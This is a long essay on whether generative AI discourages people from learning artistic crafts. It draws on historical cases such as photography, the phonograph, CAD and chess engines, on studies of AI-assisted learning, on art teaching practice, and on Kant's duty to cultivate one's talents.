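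But software can also supply ideas. Eisenmann and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, write prompts for the same two tasks. It did about as well as the artists at copying and better on average at producing something different. However, the best individual pictures came from people, and the model's pictures were less varied. A beginner could therefore leave much of the directing to a chatbot as well, and might then not learn to draw or to direct.

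These experiments all used software that is now old. *Artly* (August 2026) cites several studies in which novices gained more from AI than experts did, and others in which experts still produced better work with it. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (October 2026) compared six professionals with six people of intermediate skill, editing images with and without AI. The AI made the work less mentally demanding for the intermediate group and changed little for the professionals, but with so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also relied on questionnaires, so it can't show whose pictures were better. A useful test of current models would be to give painters, curators and people who have only ever made pictures with AI the same brief, and have judges rate the results without knowing who made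 them.

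## Did earlier tools stop people learning the crafts they made easier?

People still paint and play the piano, although critics once complained about the camera and the phonograph much as they now complain about AI. Painting could have survived even if far fewer people learned to paint, so this comparison, which defenders of AI often find reassuring, is only useful with some idea of how many people learned each craft before and after the tool arrived, and how good they became. Fairly good figures exist for pianos and chess, but those for drawing are much poorer.

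### Photography and painting

In his review of the Paris Salon of 1859, the French poet Charles Baudelaire complained that photography was a refuge for failed painters who were too lazy or too untalented to finish their studies. He thought it should only assist the arts and sciences, as shorthand assists literature, and that it would corrupt art if people used it in place of art.

Baudelaire thought that bad painters became photographers. If he was right, painting lost little, because the camera mostly attracted students who would have painted badly anyway. Critics of AI have a different fear, that the software will keep potentially good artists from learning. According to Ira Glass, many discouraged beginners have good taste, and an easier medium might attract them too.

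*Photographic Miniatures*, an 1846 article in The Spectator, was more hopeful and called photography a valuable aid to painters. It said that painted portraits had already become better likenesses because of photography, and that the camera would never replace the best of them.

The painting of portrait miniatures, small watercolour likenesses that people wore or carried in their pockets, declined sharply after photography arrived. The Royal Academy showed more than 200 miniatures by some thirty artists in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign (Quennell, 1982, *The English Miniature*). By the late 1850s they were rare there, according to Lester's *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*. In 1865 the director of the London museum now called the V&A wrote that the art had "suddenly collapsed before the cheap mechanical processes of photography" (*Portrait miniatures at the V&A*).

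Many American miniaturists also gave up their art after the invention of the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, in 1839. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, some turned to colouring photographs, and others bought the materials to offer photographs as well as miniatures. The museum also describes how these painters had trained in one another's studios. Joseph Wood joined John Wesley Jarvis's studio in 1803 and later took on Nathaniel Rogers as his own apprentice. Henry Inman spent about seven years with Jarvis and then taught Thomas Seir Cummings. A studio could train people this way only while customers paid for miniatures, so when the customers left, beginners probably lost both a reason to learn and a place to do it.

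Enthusiasts founded a society of miniature painters in London in 1896, and Lester says its annual exhibition now has around 700 works. The craft survived, but most people who want a small portrait of someone they love no longer think of having one painted.

Painting as a whole did better. The US census counted 24,873 artists and art teachers in 1900, according to Chest of Books' *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age Engaged In Gainful Occupations*. DoHistory's *Gainful Workers 10 Years Old and Over, by Occupation and Sex* lists 57,265 in 1930, including sculptors. Their number had grown about twice as fast as the population, and they outnumbered the country's 39,529 photographers. But these figures start sixty years after the daguerreotype, so they can't show how many artists there would have been without it, and they leave out everyone who drew for pleasure.

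Photography's effect on drawing as an everyday skill is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have counted how many adults sketched. Before cameras, a traveller who wanted a picture of a view had to sketch it or buy a print, so photography removed a practical reason to learn. But governments found another reason to teach drawing. In 1870 Massachusetts made it a required subject in public schools, largely because manufacturers wanted workers who could draw designs. More children may have had drawing lessons after photography than before, even if fewer adults sketched on holiday.

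Cameras and image generators both produce a finished picture with very little work by hand. But a photographer needs something to photograph, so the camera did not compete with an illustrator drawing dragons for fairy tales in 1870. An image generator can make a picture of a dragon, so it removes a reason for learning to draw that photography left in place.

### Recorded music and the piano at home

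In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, the American bandleader John Philip Sousa (1906) argued that once a family could hear music without effort from a phonograph or self-playing piano, its children would become "indifferent to practice". He predicted that teachers would run out of pupils, until only machines and professionals were left to make music. He thought social rivalry would speed this up, because parents who used to send for a music teacher when the neighbours' child started lessons would now buy a self-playing piano when the neighbours bought one.

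Sousa admitted a personal interest, since composers earned nothing from recordings of their work. *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”* (Warfield, 2009) shows that the article was part of a campaign for the copyright reform that Congress passed in 1909. Sousa's own band made many recordings. His motives are a good reason to distrust his rhetoric, but his forecast is specific enough to check.

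Paul Cromelin, vice president of the Columbia Phonograph Company, had a commercial interest in defending records. In a reply that Warfield quotes, he doubted that "mediocre piano players" would vanish, and said that if they did, homes would at least be rid of scales and exercises. He expected records to help amateurs by giving gifted people in remote places singing lessons from the greatest living artists.

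At first, piano sales seemed to prove Sousa wrong. Bluebook of Pianos' *U.S. Piano Sales History* gives a total of 261,197 for 1904 and 364,545 for 1909, the highest in its table. The total for 1923 was nearly as high. But by then more than half of the new pianos could play themselves, according to census figures in the Mechanical Music Digest, an archive for collectors. In 1909 only about 10% could. Subtracting the player pianos gives a very different picture:

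| Year | All new pianos | Player pianos | Other pianos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 364,545 | about 10% | about 330,000 |
| 1921 | 221,210 | 114,288 | 106,922 |
| 1923 | 347,589 | 194,855 | 152,734 |
| 1925 | 306,584 | 168,393 | 138,191 |
| 1927 | 218,140 | 95,454 | 122,686 |
| 1929 | 130,973 | 37,004 | 93,969 |

Sales of pianos that someone had to play fell by more than half between 1909 and 1923, while the population grew. Consistent with this decline, NBER's *Miscellaneous Products*, a chapter of a study of American manufacturing, shows that production of ordinary upright pianos, the kind most families would have bought, peaked in 1909 and that of player uprights in 1923.

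Sousa's forecast therefore looks more accurate than the totals suggest, but the figures don't prove him right. A piano lasts for decades, so families who bought one in 1909 didn't need another in 1923. A player piano also has a keyboard, and some children presumably learned on one. People had new ways to spend their money and evenings, too. Time magazine blamed radio when the value of pianos sold dropped from $67 million in 1927 to $38 million in 1929. Sales lost to radio would partly support Sousa, because radio also provides music without effort, but sales lost to cars would not.

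Sousa also claimed that people were buying fewer of the cheaper instruments. The output of guitars, banjos, violins, brass and similar instruments was 7.3% lower in 1909 than in 1904, according to The Standard's *U. S. Musical Statistics*, a newspaper summary of a census report. The fall is modest but consistent with his claim.

The number of teachers is a more direct sign of how many people were learning. The census combined them with professional musicians:

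| Year | Musicians and music teachers in the US | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 92,174 | 121 |
| 1910 | 139,310 | 151 |
| 1920 | 130,265 | 123 |
| 1930 | 165,128 | 134 |

Their number rose by half in the decade when Sousa wrote, then fell in the 1910s as the phonograph business grew. American factories made $11.7 million worth of phonographs, records and supplies in 1909, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Musical Instruments and Materials*, and about $159 million worth of machines and records in 1919, according to *Phonographs*, a newspaper item from the 1920s. (Some of that growth was inflation.) The drop in their number was entirely among women, whose number fell by 14% while the number of men rose slightly. Sousa would have expected this drop if most of these women taught children at home. But women were also moving into other work, and the number of female schoolteachers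 rose by a third in the same decade.

By 1930 there were more musicians and music teachers than ever, though fewer per person than in 1910. Sousa was wrong that teachers would be left without pupils. Schools took over some of the teaching, and instrument makers, who needed new customers, helped pay for a national contest of school bands in Chicago in 1923. Children who might once have learned the piano because their mothers played could now learn an instrument such as the clarinet in a school band.

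Some people learned from the machines themselves. The jazz cornettist Bix Beiderbecke taught himself partly by playing along with records, and is said to have slowed the turntable down to catch the notes. This resembles the copying in Ishibashi and Okada's experiment. He could compare his playing with the record and replay it as often as he liked. Sousa believed that only a "living, breathing example" could move a student to play, and he couldn't imagine a phonograph doing so. Still, most people who bought the same records as Beiderbecke surely never picked up an instrument.

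Records may also have changed what amateurs aimed for. Sousa feared that children who heard only phonographs would become "human phonographs". Lost Magazine's *John Philip Sousa vs. "Canned Music"* notes that audiences later praised amateurs for sounding "just like a record".

In *Rock Music and Technology*, the music historian Mark Katz argues that neither side was clearly right. He accepts that parlour recitals and town bands have waned, but points out that millions of people now make music for love with the latest technology. His examples include students who layer ready-made loops on a computer, and players of *Guitar Hero*, a video game in which pressing buttons on a plastic guitar triggers recorded sounds. Someone who arranges loops has to decide which sounds go together, while a *Guitar Hero* player mostly learns to press buttons in time. Neither learns to play the guitar, so counting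 both as amateur musicians can hide a fall in the number of people who learn to play it.

A family that only wanted to hear a waltz could put on a record instead of playing it themselves, much as someone who only wants a picture can now use an image generator instead of drawing. But a record could only repeat what a musician had already played. A girl in 1920 who wanted a song about her own dog had to write it or find someone who could. A girl today can generate one in under a minute, so generative AI offers an alternative to learning for people who want something new, which recordings hardly did.

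### Computer-aided design and sketching

In *The Craftsman* (2008), the sociologist Richard Sennett accepted that drawing software was fast and precise but objected to using it in place of the repeated drawing through which architects come to understand a building. He quotes a young architect who found that drawing a site by hand, with its contours and trees, fixed it in the mind in a way that having a computer redraw it did not. On this account, an architect who has software regenerate a staircase, instead of redrawing it and thinking about it each time, may never notice that it is too steep.

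Sennett relied on the accounts of experienced designers, most of whom had learned to draw before they learned the software. They could describe what they missed when they stopped drawing, which is evidence about losing a skill. But they could not easily judge whether a student who had never drawn could get to know a site equally well by rotating a model on a screen.

Design schools provide better evidence about beginners. Islas Munoz and colleagues, who tested sketching with a modern AI tool, also review what happened when 3D computer-aided design (CAD) became popular in the late 1980s. Universities were cutting costs, and many chose to teach CAD over sketching because they thought it suited industry better and because teaching hand drawing cost more. By about 2000, researchers were reporting that students had poor basic drawing skills and trouble visualising objects, and that many had not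 been taught CAD properly either.

Some people had expected computers to free up time for drawing lessons. According to Islas Munoz and colleagues, the extra CAD training instead took time away from observational drawing and from the quick sketches designers make while looking for an idea. CAD replaced the slow work of drafting exact plans but could not replace either of these skills. Students got less practice in both because schools have limited hours and budgets.

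Of the four cases, this one supports the critics most clearly, though the evidence has gaps. Islas Munoz and colleagues summarise other people's research and give no scores for students' drawing before and after the change. Many of those who reported a decline worked in design education and cared about drawing, and teachers in every generation tend to think that students used to be better. The budget cuts might also have reduced drawing lessons even without CAD. The loss was uneven too. Schools that teach car design, for example, have tended to keep sketching.

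An image generator does much more of a designer's work than CAD, which needs someone to decide where the roof ends. Image generators can also sketch, so if schools gave up teaching sketching for CAD, which couldn't, they will have a stronger excuse to do so for image generators.

### Chess and Go

In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied whether training with chess computers made players better at playing people. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were almost impossible to get in the Soviet Union until about 1989. They compared players from the two regions between 1970 and 2000, using data on about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games.

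Their main measure was the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when she loses, by an amount that depends on how strong her opponent was. Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on average. The standard formula turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

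A player with an 11-point advantage has an expected score of 0.516, compared with 0.5 for equal players, so the gain is small. But this gain is averaged over everyone who could have bought a chess computer, including people who never did, so those who trained with one probably gained more.

The timing suggests that computers caused the improvement. Players in the two regions followed the same trend before 1977, Western players pulled ahead while only they had the computers, and the difference faded after 1989. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale that year benefited, which makes sense if a player learns most from replies she can't predict. Players with few chess events nearby gained more than those with many, so the computers seem to have stood in for missing human opponents.

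The computers were not a perfect substitute for human opponents, because they did not blunder from tiredness or distraction as people do. Players with access to computers became worse at punishing a human opponent's blunders. They also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed the practice. An artist who learned only from AI might have a similar gap. For example, a young editor who has mostly read fluent drafts from a chatbot may not know what to do with a clumsy chapter by a talented novelist.

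Everyone in this study already played in tournaments, and the weakest had ratings of about 1,800, compared with roughly 800 for a novice. The study can show that computers helped committed players improve, but not whether computers led more or fewer people to take up chess.

Something similar happened in Go, but much faster. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals soon began training with programs stronger than any human. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used such a program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after the programs appeared. They also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

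The rise in new moves doesn't necessarily conflict with the brainstorming experiments, in which AI tended to make people's ideas more alike. Shin and colleagues compared each move with earlier games, so professionals could all have adopted the same new openings and their moves would still have counted as new. Some of the improvement may also come from memorising the openings a program recommends. Even so, a player has to choose her own moves once her opponent leaves the opening she prepared.

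Chess and Go are a flattering comparison for AI in the arts for two reasons. First, a program's ratings of a player's moves are nearly always right, while a chatbot's assessment of a short story is much less reliable. Second, tournament players may train with any machine but have to play without one, so a player who only copied the computer's moves at home would soon lose.

Some chess tournaments allow computers. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary tournaments, tournaments where people play with a computer's help, and tournaments between computers. It found that when AI was used, people's traditional chess skills no longer gave them an advantage. Players still had a reason to keep those skills because other tournaments banned computers. If every tournament had allowed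 them, ambitious beginners might have spent their time learning to manage the software instead.

### Why the outcomes differed

The cases differ in how much of the work the tool did, whether anyone still wanted the unaided skill, and whether schools or teachers kept teaching it. The table lists miniatures separately from other painting because the two fared so differently.

| Craft | What the tool replaced | Demand for unaided skill | Teaching | Result |
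|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait miniatures | The whole likeness | Collapsed | Studios lost their customers | Nearly died out, later revived on a small scale |
| Other painting and drawing | Likenesses, but not imagined scenes | Continued | Continued, and grew in some schools | Professionals increased; amateurs unknown |
| Playing music | The whole performance, for listeners | Fell at home, continued on stage | Continued, partly in schools | Far fewer ordinary pianos sold, but many musicians |
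| Sketching in design | Exact plans, but not sketches | Continued in some fields | Many schools cut it | Reports of weaker drawing |
| Chess and Go | Opponents and analysis in training | Required by the rules | Continued, with help from machines | Tournament players improved |

Demand and teaching fit the outcomes better than how much of the craft each tool replaced. CAD took over only part of a designer's drawing, but students still seem to have become worse at the rest, while conservatories are still full even though a record supplies a whole performance. Crafts lasted where people still had to perform unaided or where schools insisted on teaching them. Miniature painting had little of either and nearly disappeared. With so few cases, this is only a plausible pattern. Demand and teaching are also hard to separate, because schools tend to teach what employers want.

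Someone who types a request for a whole illustration is much like a person who went to a photographer instead of a painter for a small portrait. An artist who uses AI to criticise her own drawings is more like a chess player who studies with an engine. The same software allows both uses, so the history doesn't show which precedent will apply.

For many kinds of art, demand for unaided skill looks weak. A client who needs a picture of a lighthouse usually cares how it looks and what it costs. Some buyers may insist on work by people, but this is harder to enforce than in chess, because a publisher can't watch a novelist for a year the way an arbiter can watch a four-hour game. Demand for unaided skill is safer in live music and improvised theatre, where the audience sees who is performing. On this reasoning, AI is less likely to discourage people from learning the violin than from learning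 to illustrate book covers, even if it becomes equally good at both.

Art schools still decide what to teach. The history of CAD suggests that a school could harm its students' drawing without deciding that drawing is unimportant, by giving the hours to something cheaper that employers seem to want. Schools may also have less time to decide. The phonograph took decades to reach most homes, but many of the young Americans surveyed by Lira and colleagues were already generating images about three years after the software became widely available.

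### Survival with fewer learners

An art can look healthy to its audience long after most people have stopped learning it. Suppose 1,000 children in a city take piano lessons and ten of them become concert pianists. If recordings lead the 800 least interested to stop, the remaining 200 may still include all ten. A critic at their concerts would hear no decline and would conclude that recordings had done no harm.

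Something like this may have happened to the piano. The violin students in Berlin and Cleveland still practised intensively a century after the phonograph, and there is no sign that serious pianists practise less. But Americans bought about four new pianos for every 1,000 people in 1909, 1.3 in 1978 and 0.2 in 2007. These figures overstate the decline in playing, because old pianos remain in use and many beginners now learn on electronic keyboards, most of which the totals seem to leave out. Still, listening to professional pianists would not have revealed a decline this large.

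A fall in the number of learners doesn't show that everyone who stopped lost something they wanted. Many children in 1906 practised scales because their parents made them, and some were surely glad to stop. We also can't tell from the figures which girls would have given up anyway and which would have loved playing.

The same difficulty will arise with AI unless someone collects better records than Sousa's generation did. Records of sketchbook sales and evening class enrolments would help, as would a yearly test in which a sample of teenagers draw a chair by hand. The earlier the tests begin, the better, because each year fewer of the teenagers will have learned to draw before they had an image generator.

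## Which ways of using AI leave room for learning?

An art student who uses AI may make most of the decisions herself or almost none, depending on what she asks it to do, whereas chess players who train with a computer still have to choose their own moves. If the student wants a picture of a fox asleep on a garden wall, she could ask AI to produce the picture, supply photographs or drawings of foxes as references, criticise a fox she has drawn, or demonstrate how to draw one.

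| Use of AI | What the software decides | What the student still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the work | Pose, proportions, line, light and colour | What to ask for and which result to keep |
| Supplying references | How the foxes in the references look | What to take from them, and everything in her own drawing |
| Giving critique | Which faults to mention and what to suggest | Everything in the first drawing, and which advice to follow |
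| Demonstrating steps | The method and the order of the steps | How to carry out each step, if she draws along |

Critique looks like the safest of these uses, but the software finds the mistakes, and a learner needs to practise finding them herself. She could still do so by writing down what she thinks is wrong with her fox before asking the software. Only watching a demonstration will do little for her control of the pencil. The uses also overlap. A program that points out a short leg may offer to redraw it, and a student who traces a reference no longer makes most of the decisions in the table.

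The best evidence on how the form of help affects learning comes from experiments in mathematics, programming and essay writing, none of which tested artistic skill.

### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

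During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, and others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third set of classes had a version designed as a tutor. Teachers gave it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to offer hints without giving away the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the average scores without AI and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Added together, they give these scores out of 100:

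| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores by about 17% (d = −0.2). The tutor version avoided nearly all of this harm. Judged by practice scores alone, it would have seemed very successful, but it didn't improve exam scores. The margin of error allows for a gain or loss of only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

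When the researchers repeatedly sent the ordinary chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Yet there was little sign that students did worse in the exam on the topics where it made more errors of logic, as they might have if its mistakes had misled them. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used it as a crutch. If so, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't solve the problem, and might tempt students to rely on it more.

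Unlike the ordinary version, the tutor version gave hints and had the teachers' solutions. The experiment can't show how much each difference mattered. The solutions would also be hard to replicate in an art class. A teacher can supply the correct answer to an equation, but there is no correct picture of a sleeping fox for the software to steer a student towards.

An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use any AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a test taken without AI. About three quarters of the gain remained a week later, when they also wrote clearer and more relevant essays unaided.

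About half of the students who used AI asked it mainly for explanations, and their gains in test scores lasted. Around a third mainly had it do the work, and their essays were better at first but not a week later. The students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The results may also differ from those in Turkey because the tasks were different. A clear explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but solving equations takes practice, as drawing does.

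Liu and colleagues found a similar split among people solving fraction problems, between those who asked the AI for hints and those who asked it for answers. The two groups had done about equally well on a short test before they got the AI. Between that test and the last one, the share of problems solved rose by 5 percentage points among people who asked for hints and fell by 10 among people who asked for answers. Their similar scores on the first test make it less likely that the people who asked for answers were worse at fractions to begin with, although they may have cared less.

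Researchers can also influence how people use AI without forbidding anything. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people requested more help when it was cheap. The performance of people with cheap help improved by 1.32 points between the first and last phases, compared with 1.66 for people with more expensive help and 1.95 for people without AI. The difference between 1.32 and 1.95 could easily be due to chance, although the order of the three groups is what critics of AI would predict.

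### Six ways to learn a programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment on programmers cited earlier as an example of failing to acquire a skill. The 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and half had an AI assistant that could write all of the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67% (d = 0.74), according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works.

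Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings of the people with AI and sorted nearly all of them into six groups by how they had used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
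| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. Two of these groups had the assistant write code for them, so receiving finished work didn't necessarily prevent learning. This fits Lira and colleagues' finding that people learned from just reading a rewritten letter.

The people who had AI fix or check their code got the lowest scores and took the longest. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and their lead on the quiz was largest on questions about finding errors. This suggests a risk in using AI for critique. A student could ask a chatbot what is wrong with her drawing of a fox, make the change it recommends, and repeat this until it finds nothing else to fix, without working out why the legs looked odd.

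These groups are tiny, and the 86% score comes from two people. Better programmers may also have been more likely to ask about concepts. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the comparison doesn't show that any way of using AI caused people to learn more.

### What the writer contributes

In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation*, Umarova, Wise and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool that asks questions is better for writers than one that finishes their sentences. Each of 29 college students wrote two essays based on charts about subjects such as climate change. The software suggested possible next sentences for one essay and questions to think about for the other.

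Students developed somewhat more ideas with the software's questions, but it mattered much more whether they explored ideas of their own. One student who got an awkward suggestion about efficient road networks wondered what it had to do with climate change, looked into city planning, and took the essay in that direction, rather than just accepting or rejecting the suggestion. Two others requested lots of questions, sorted them by topic and edited them into prose, so a tool meant to make them think ended up writing for them. One participant laughed when they finally read an article assembled from the software's suggestions, and said it didn't make sense.

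Umarova and colleagues measured ideas only while students had the software, so they can't say who would later write better alone. They also didn't assign students to explore or not. A student with little to say about gun violence would probably have produced few ideas and relied on the suggestions, whichever tool she had. Still, the two students who got around the questions show that a well-designed tool can't guarantee its user will think.

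### Drawing first or generating first

A student who draws a fox before generating one can compare her attempt with the software's. If she generates one first, she may never find out what she would have drawn. One of the novice artists described earlier lost a round-faced character this way.

The best-known evidence on whether to use AI before or after working unaided comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues. They had 54 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Only 18 came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT group wrote unaided and the unaided group used ChatGPT. Those who had started unaided remembered their essays better, and brain recordings suggested that they were more engaged.

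The sample was very small, so this result is suggestive at most. The groups also differed in more than the order in which they had used ChatGPT, because in the fourth session one group wrote with it and the other wrote alone. And stronger brain activity doesn't show that anyone had become a better writer.

Research on design gives another reason to draw first. Seeing an example can narrow the ideas people come up with afterward, an effect designers call "design fixation." In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch characters that could represent a friendly chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, which had 14 distinctive features. One group could look for inspiration on Google Images, another could generate pictures with Midjourney, and the third had no help.

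People using Midjourney copied more features from the example than the other groups. They also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people without help. Some of their fixation on the example seems to have started with their prompts, since people who ask for a picture of what they already have in mind get something similar back. Writing prompts also left less time for sketching.

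The experiment took place in May 2023 with software that is now old, so it is mainly of historical interest. Its participants also gave Midjourney only written prompts. *Inkspire* (2025) cites a second study with similar results for text-only generators, and explores starting from a designer's sketches instead. It also reviews other possible remedies, including making the generated images less polished. A rough image might leave a student more to work out for herself, though a sketchbook can do the same.

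### Tools for learning to draw

Several research teams have built AI tools meant to help people draw better. *Artly* is the clearest example of a tool that critiques drawings. An artist uploads her illustration and some reference pictures, which the software uses to suggest labels for the style she is aiming at. It then comments on things like anatomy, perspective and colour. She can ask for more detail, including instructions for fixing a particular fault, such as how far to move an eye with an editing tool. Following those instructions might fix this face without helping her notice the same fault in the next one.

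The 38 digital artists who tried the tool for about half an hour mostly found it helpful. One said it had sharpened their critical eye. The exceptions were among the most experienced, some of whom found the comments vague or too basic. The artists were online followers of one of the tool's creators, a professional artist with an audience of more than 250,000, so they may have been inclined to like it.

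Twenty of the artists could also generate variations of their picture to use as references, and eight did. These eight looked at the written feedback less often than the others. They tended to feel more creative but were slightly less likely to say they had gained new ideas. With so few people, these differences are weak evidence, but they suggest that offering pictures alongside criticism could distract people from the criticism.

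The study measured participants' opinions and how often they used each feature. Four also sent in pictures from before and after they used the feedback. Even if the later pictures were better, they would be assisted work, because the artists had received advice on those pictures.

*SakugaFlow* (Kawamura and Rekimoto, 2025) describes a tool that demonstrates an illustration in four stages: rough sketch, line art, colouring and finishing. A beginner can change the picture at each stage and ask a chatbot about anatomy or the direction of the light. The tool shows some of what a finished image leaves out, and someone who notices a short arm in the rough sketch can fix it before colouring it.

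However, the software can generate the picture at every stage from written requests, so a beginner could approve four pictures in a row without drawing a line. The image model was also built to make finished pictures, so its sketches may not be the ones an artist would need to make. Kawamura and Rekimoto did not test users' opinions or skill, and they leave user studies to future work.

Orlando, Groshev and Castelló Ferrer (2026), in *Alfred*, came closer to measuring improvement. Alfred is a robotic arm with a projector. A camera above the desk photographs a person's drawing, and the arm projects reference pictures or tutorials onto the paper, either beside the drawing or directly over it. Thirty-six people each chose a car, a motorbike, a lion or an elephant and drew it three times, first without help, then with either Alfred or ChatGPT, and finally with the other one.

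Three professors of art and design ranked each person's drawings. The one made with Alfred came first in 33 of 36 cases, and the unaided one never did. Some of the improvement over the unaided drawing probably came from practice, since everyone drew unaided first. Practice can't easily explain Alfred's lead over ChatGPT, because half the participants used Alfred before ChatGPT and half used it after.

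But people can trace a projected lion, which would improve their drawing's proportions even if they learned nothing about lions. A fourth drawing, made without help, would have shown whether they had learned anything. The researchers included such a test for mathematics. About 35 minutes after solving an equation with help, people solved another alone. Those who had used Alfred averaged 7.0 out of 10, and those who had used ChatGPT averaged 4.4.

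Orlando and colleagues credit the projector, which kept people's attention on the paper. But Alfred was also set up to give hints for mathematics instead of solutions, while people using ChatGPT could presumably ask for the answer. The result may therefore be due more to the hints, as in the Turkish classrooms, than to the robot.

None of the three projects measured whether anyone's unaided drawing improved. They show that researchers can build software that leaves more of the drawing to the learner, and that some artists like it.

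### Teaching and assessment

Art teachers in 2026 can't wait for that evidence, because many of their students already use AI every week. Three practices follow fairly naturally from the research: having students draw before they generate images, asking for a record of how they made the work, and assessing some work done without AI.

Art classes could follow the order of Kapur's lessons in Singapore, where pupils tried a problem before the teacher explained it. Students could spend twenty minutes drawing a fox from imagination, then generate several foxes and list how the software had treated the weight of the body or the curve of the tail differently. They would then put the generated pictures away and draw the fox again. The second drawing matters most, because a student who skips it has only replaced her own drawing with a better one. The Chinese schoolchildren who built dragons could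 also have worked in this order, sketching the eyes before they looked at generated ones.

The instructors in the Chinese character-design course had to judge authorship from finished projects. They would have learned more from process records, such as early sketches, discarded versions and a few sentences on why a student changed her mind. These records would also show whether she used AI for references or for the picture itself.

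But a record is easy to fake. A student using SakugaFlow could hand in a rough sketch, line art and a colour study without having drawn any of them. A teacher could check by watching her redraw the fox's head facing the other way. This takes five minutes per student, so in a class of thirty it may make sense to check only a few each week.

Unaided assessment needs supervision too. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Students given homework marked "no AI" would probably break the rule at least as often. Chinese art schools have long had applicants draw and paint by hand in a supervised exam, and a teacher can run a smaller version with little equipment. The test could also cover taste, by having students mark and explain the faults in an unfamiliar drawing.

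An exam at the end won't necessarily stop students from relying on AI beforehand. In the Turkish study, the exam counted towards students' grades, and those with the ordinary chatbot still did worse in it. But their practice scores also counted, which rewarded them for copying answers. An art teacher could avoid this by leaving practice drawings ungraded, so that students couldn't raise their grades by handing in generated ones.

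## Is anything of moral value lost when people skip the craft?

Teachers who have students draw a fox before generating one with AI assume that drawing is worth learning. A student could fairly ask why, since she loses nothing important by never learning to shoe a horse and might come to feel the same about drawing.

In the experiments described earlier, people who had used AI sometimes learned less than others and sometimes more. Suppose a woman who would have become a decent painter never learns to paint because an image generator satisfies her. Philosophers have offered at least four reasons to think she misses something valuable. All four are older than today's image generators, so each needs some adapting.

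### A duty to develop one's talents

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a comfortably off man who would rather enjoy himself than cultivate a talent that would make him useful for all sorts of purposes. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone live this way, as if by a law of nature. Kant thinks a world in which everyone neglected their talents could exist, but that a rational being can't will it. Such a being necessarily wants his abilities developed, because they serve "all kinds of possible aims".

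Applied to AI, the argument would go like this:

1. Everyone has a duty to develop their abilities.
2. Drawing, writing and composing are abilities.
3. A person who has software draw, write and compose for her does not develop them.
4. Therefore she neglects a duty.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Kant means a wide duty, which gives people an aim and leaves them to decide how to pursue it. A strict duty, by contrast, rules out particular acts, such as making a promise you intend to break. In his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant let each person choose which abilities to put first, according to the kind of life they want. A nurse who spends her evenings learning Portuguese and uses AI to generate the pictures for her daughter's party is developing her abilities, even though drawing isn't one of them.

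Scholars dispute how much freedom wide, or imperfect, duties leave. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* points out that Kant defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception for the sake of inclination. This suggests that imperfect duties do allow such exceptions. If so, the nurse may also skip Portuguese when she would rather watch television. Pauline Kleingeld gives the definition less weight because she thinks Kant was only using it to organise his examples. But even a stricter reading would not single out drawing as the talent everyone must develop.

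Vogt argues that, for Kant, the duty to cultivate one's non-moral capacities significantly limits what one owes to other people. On this view, someone who spends Saturday painting instead of volunteering isn't necessarily being selfish.

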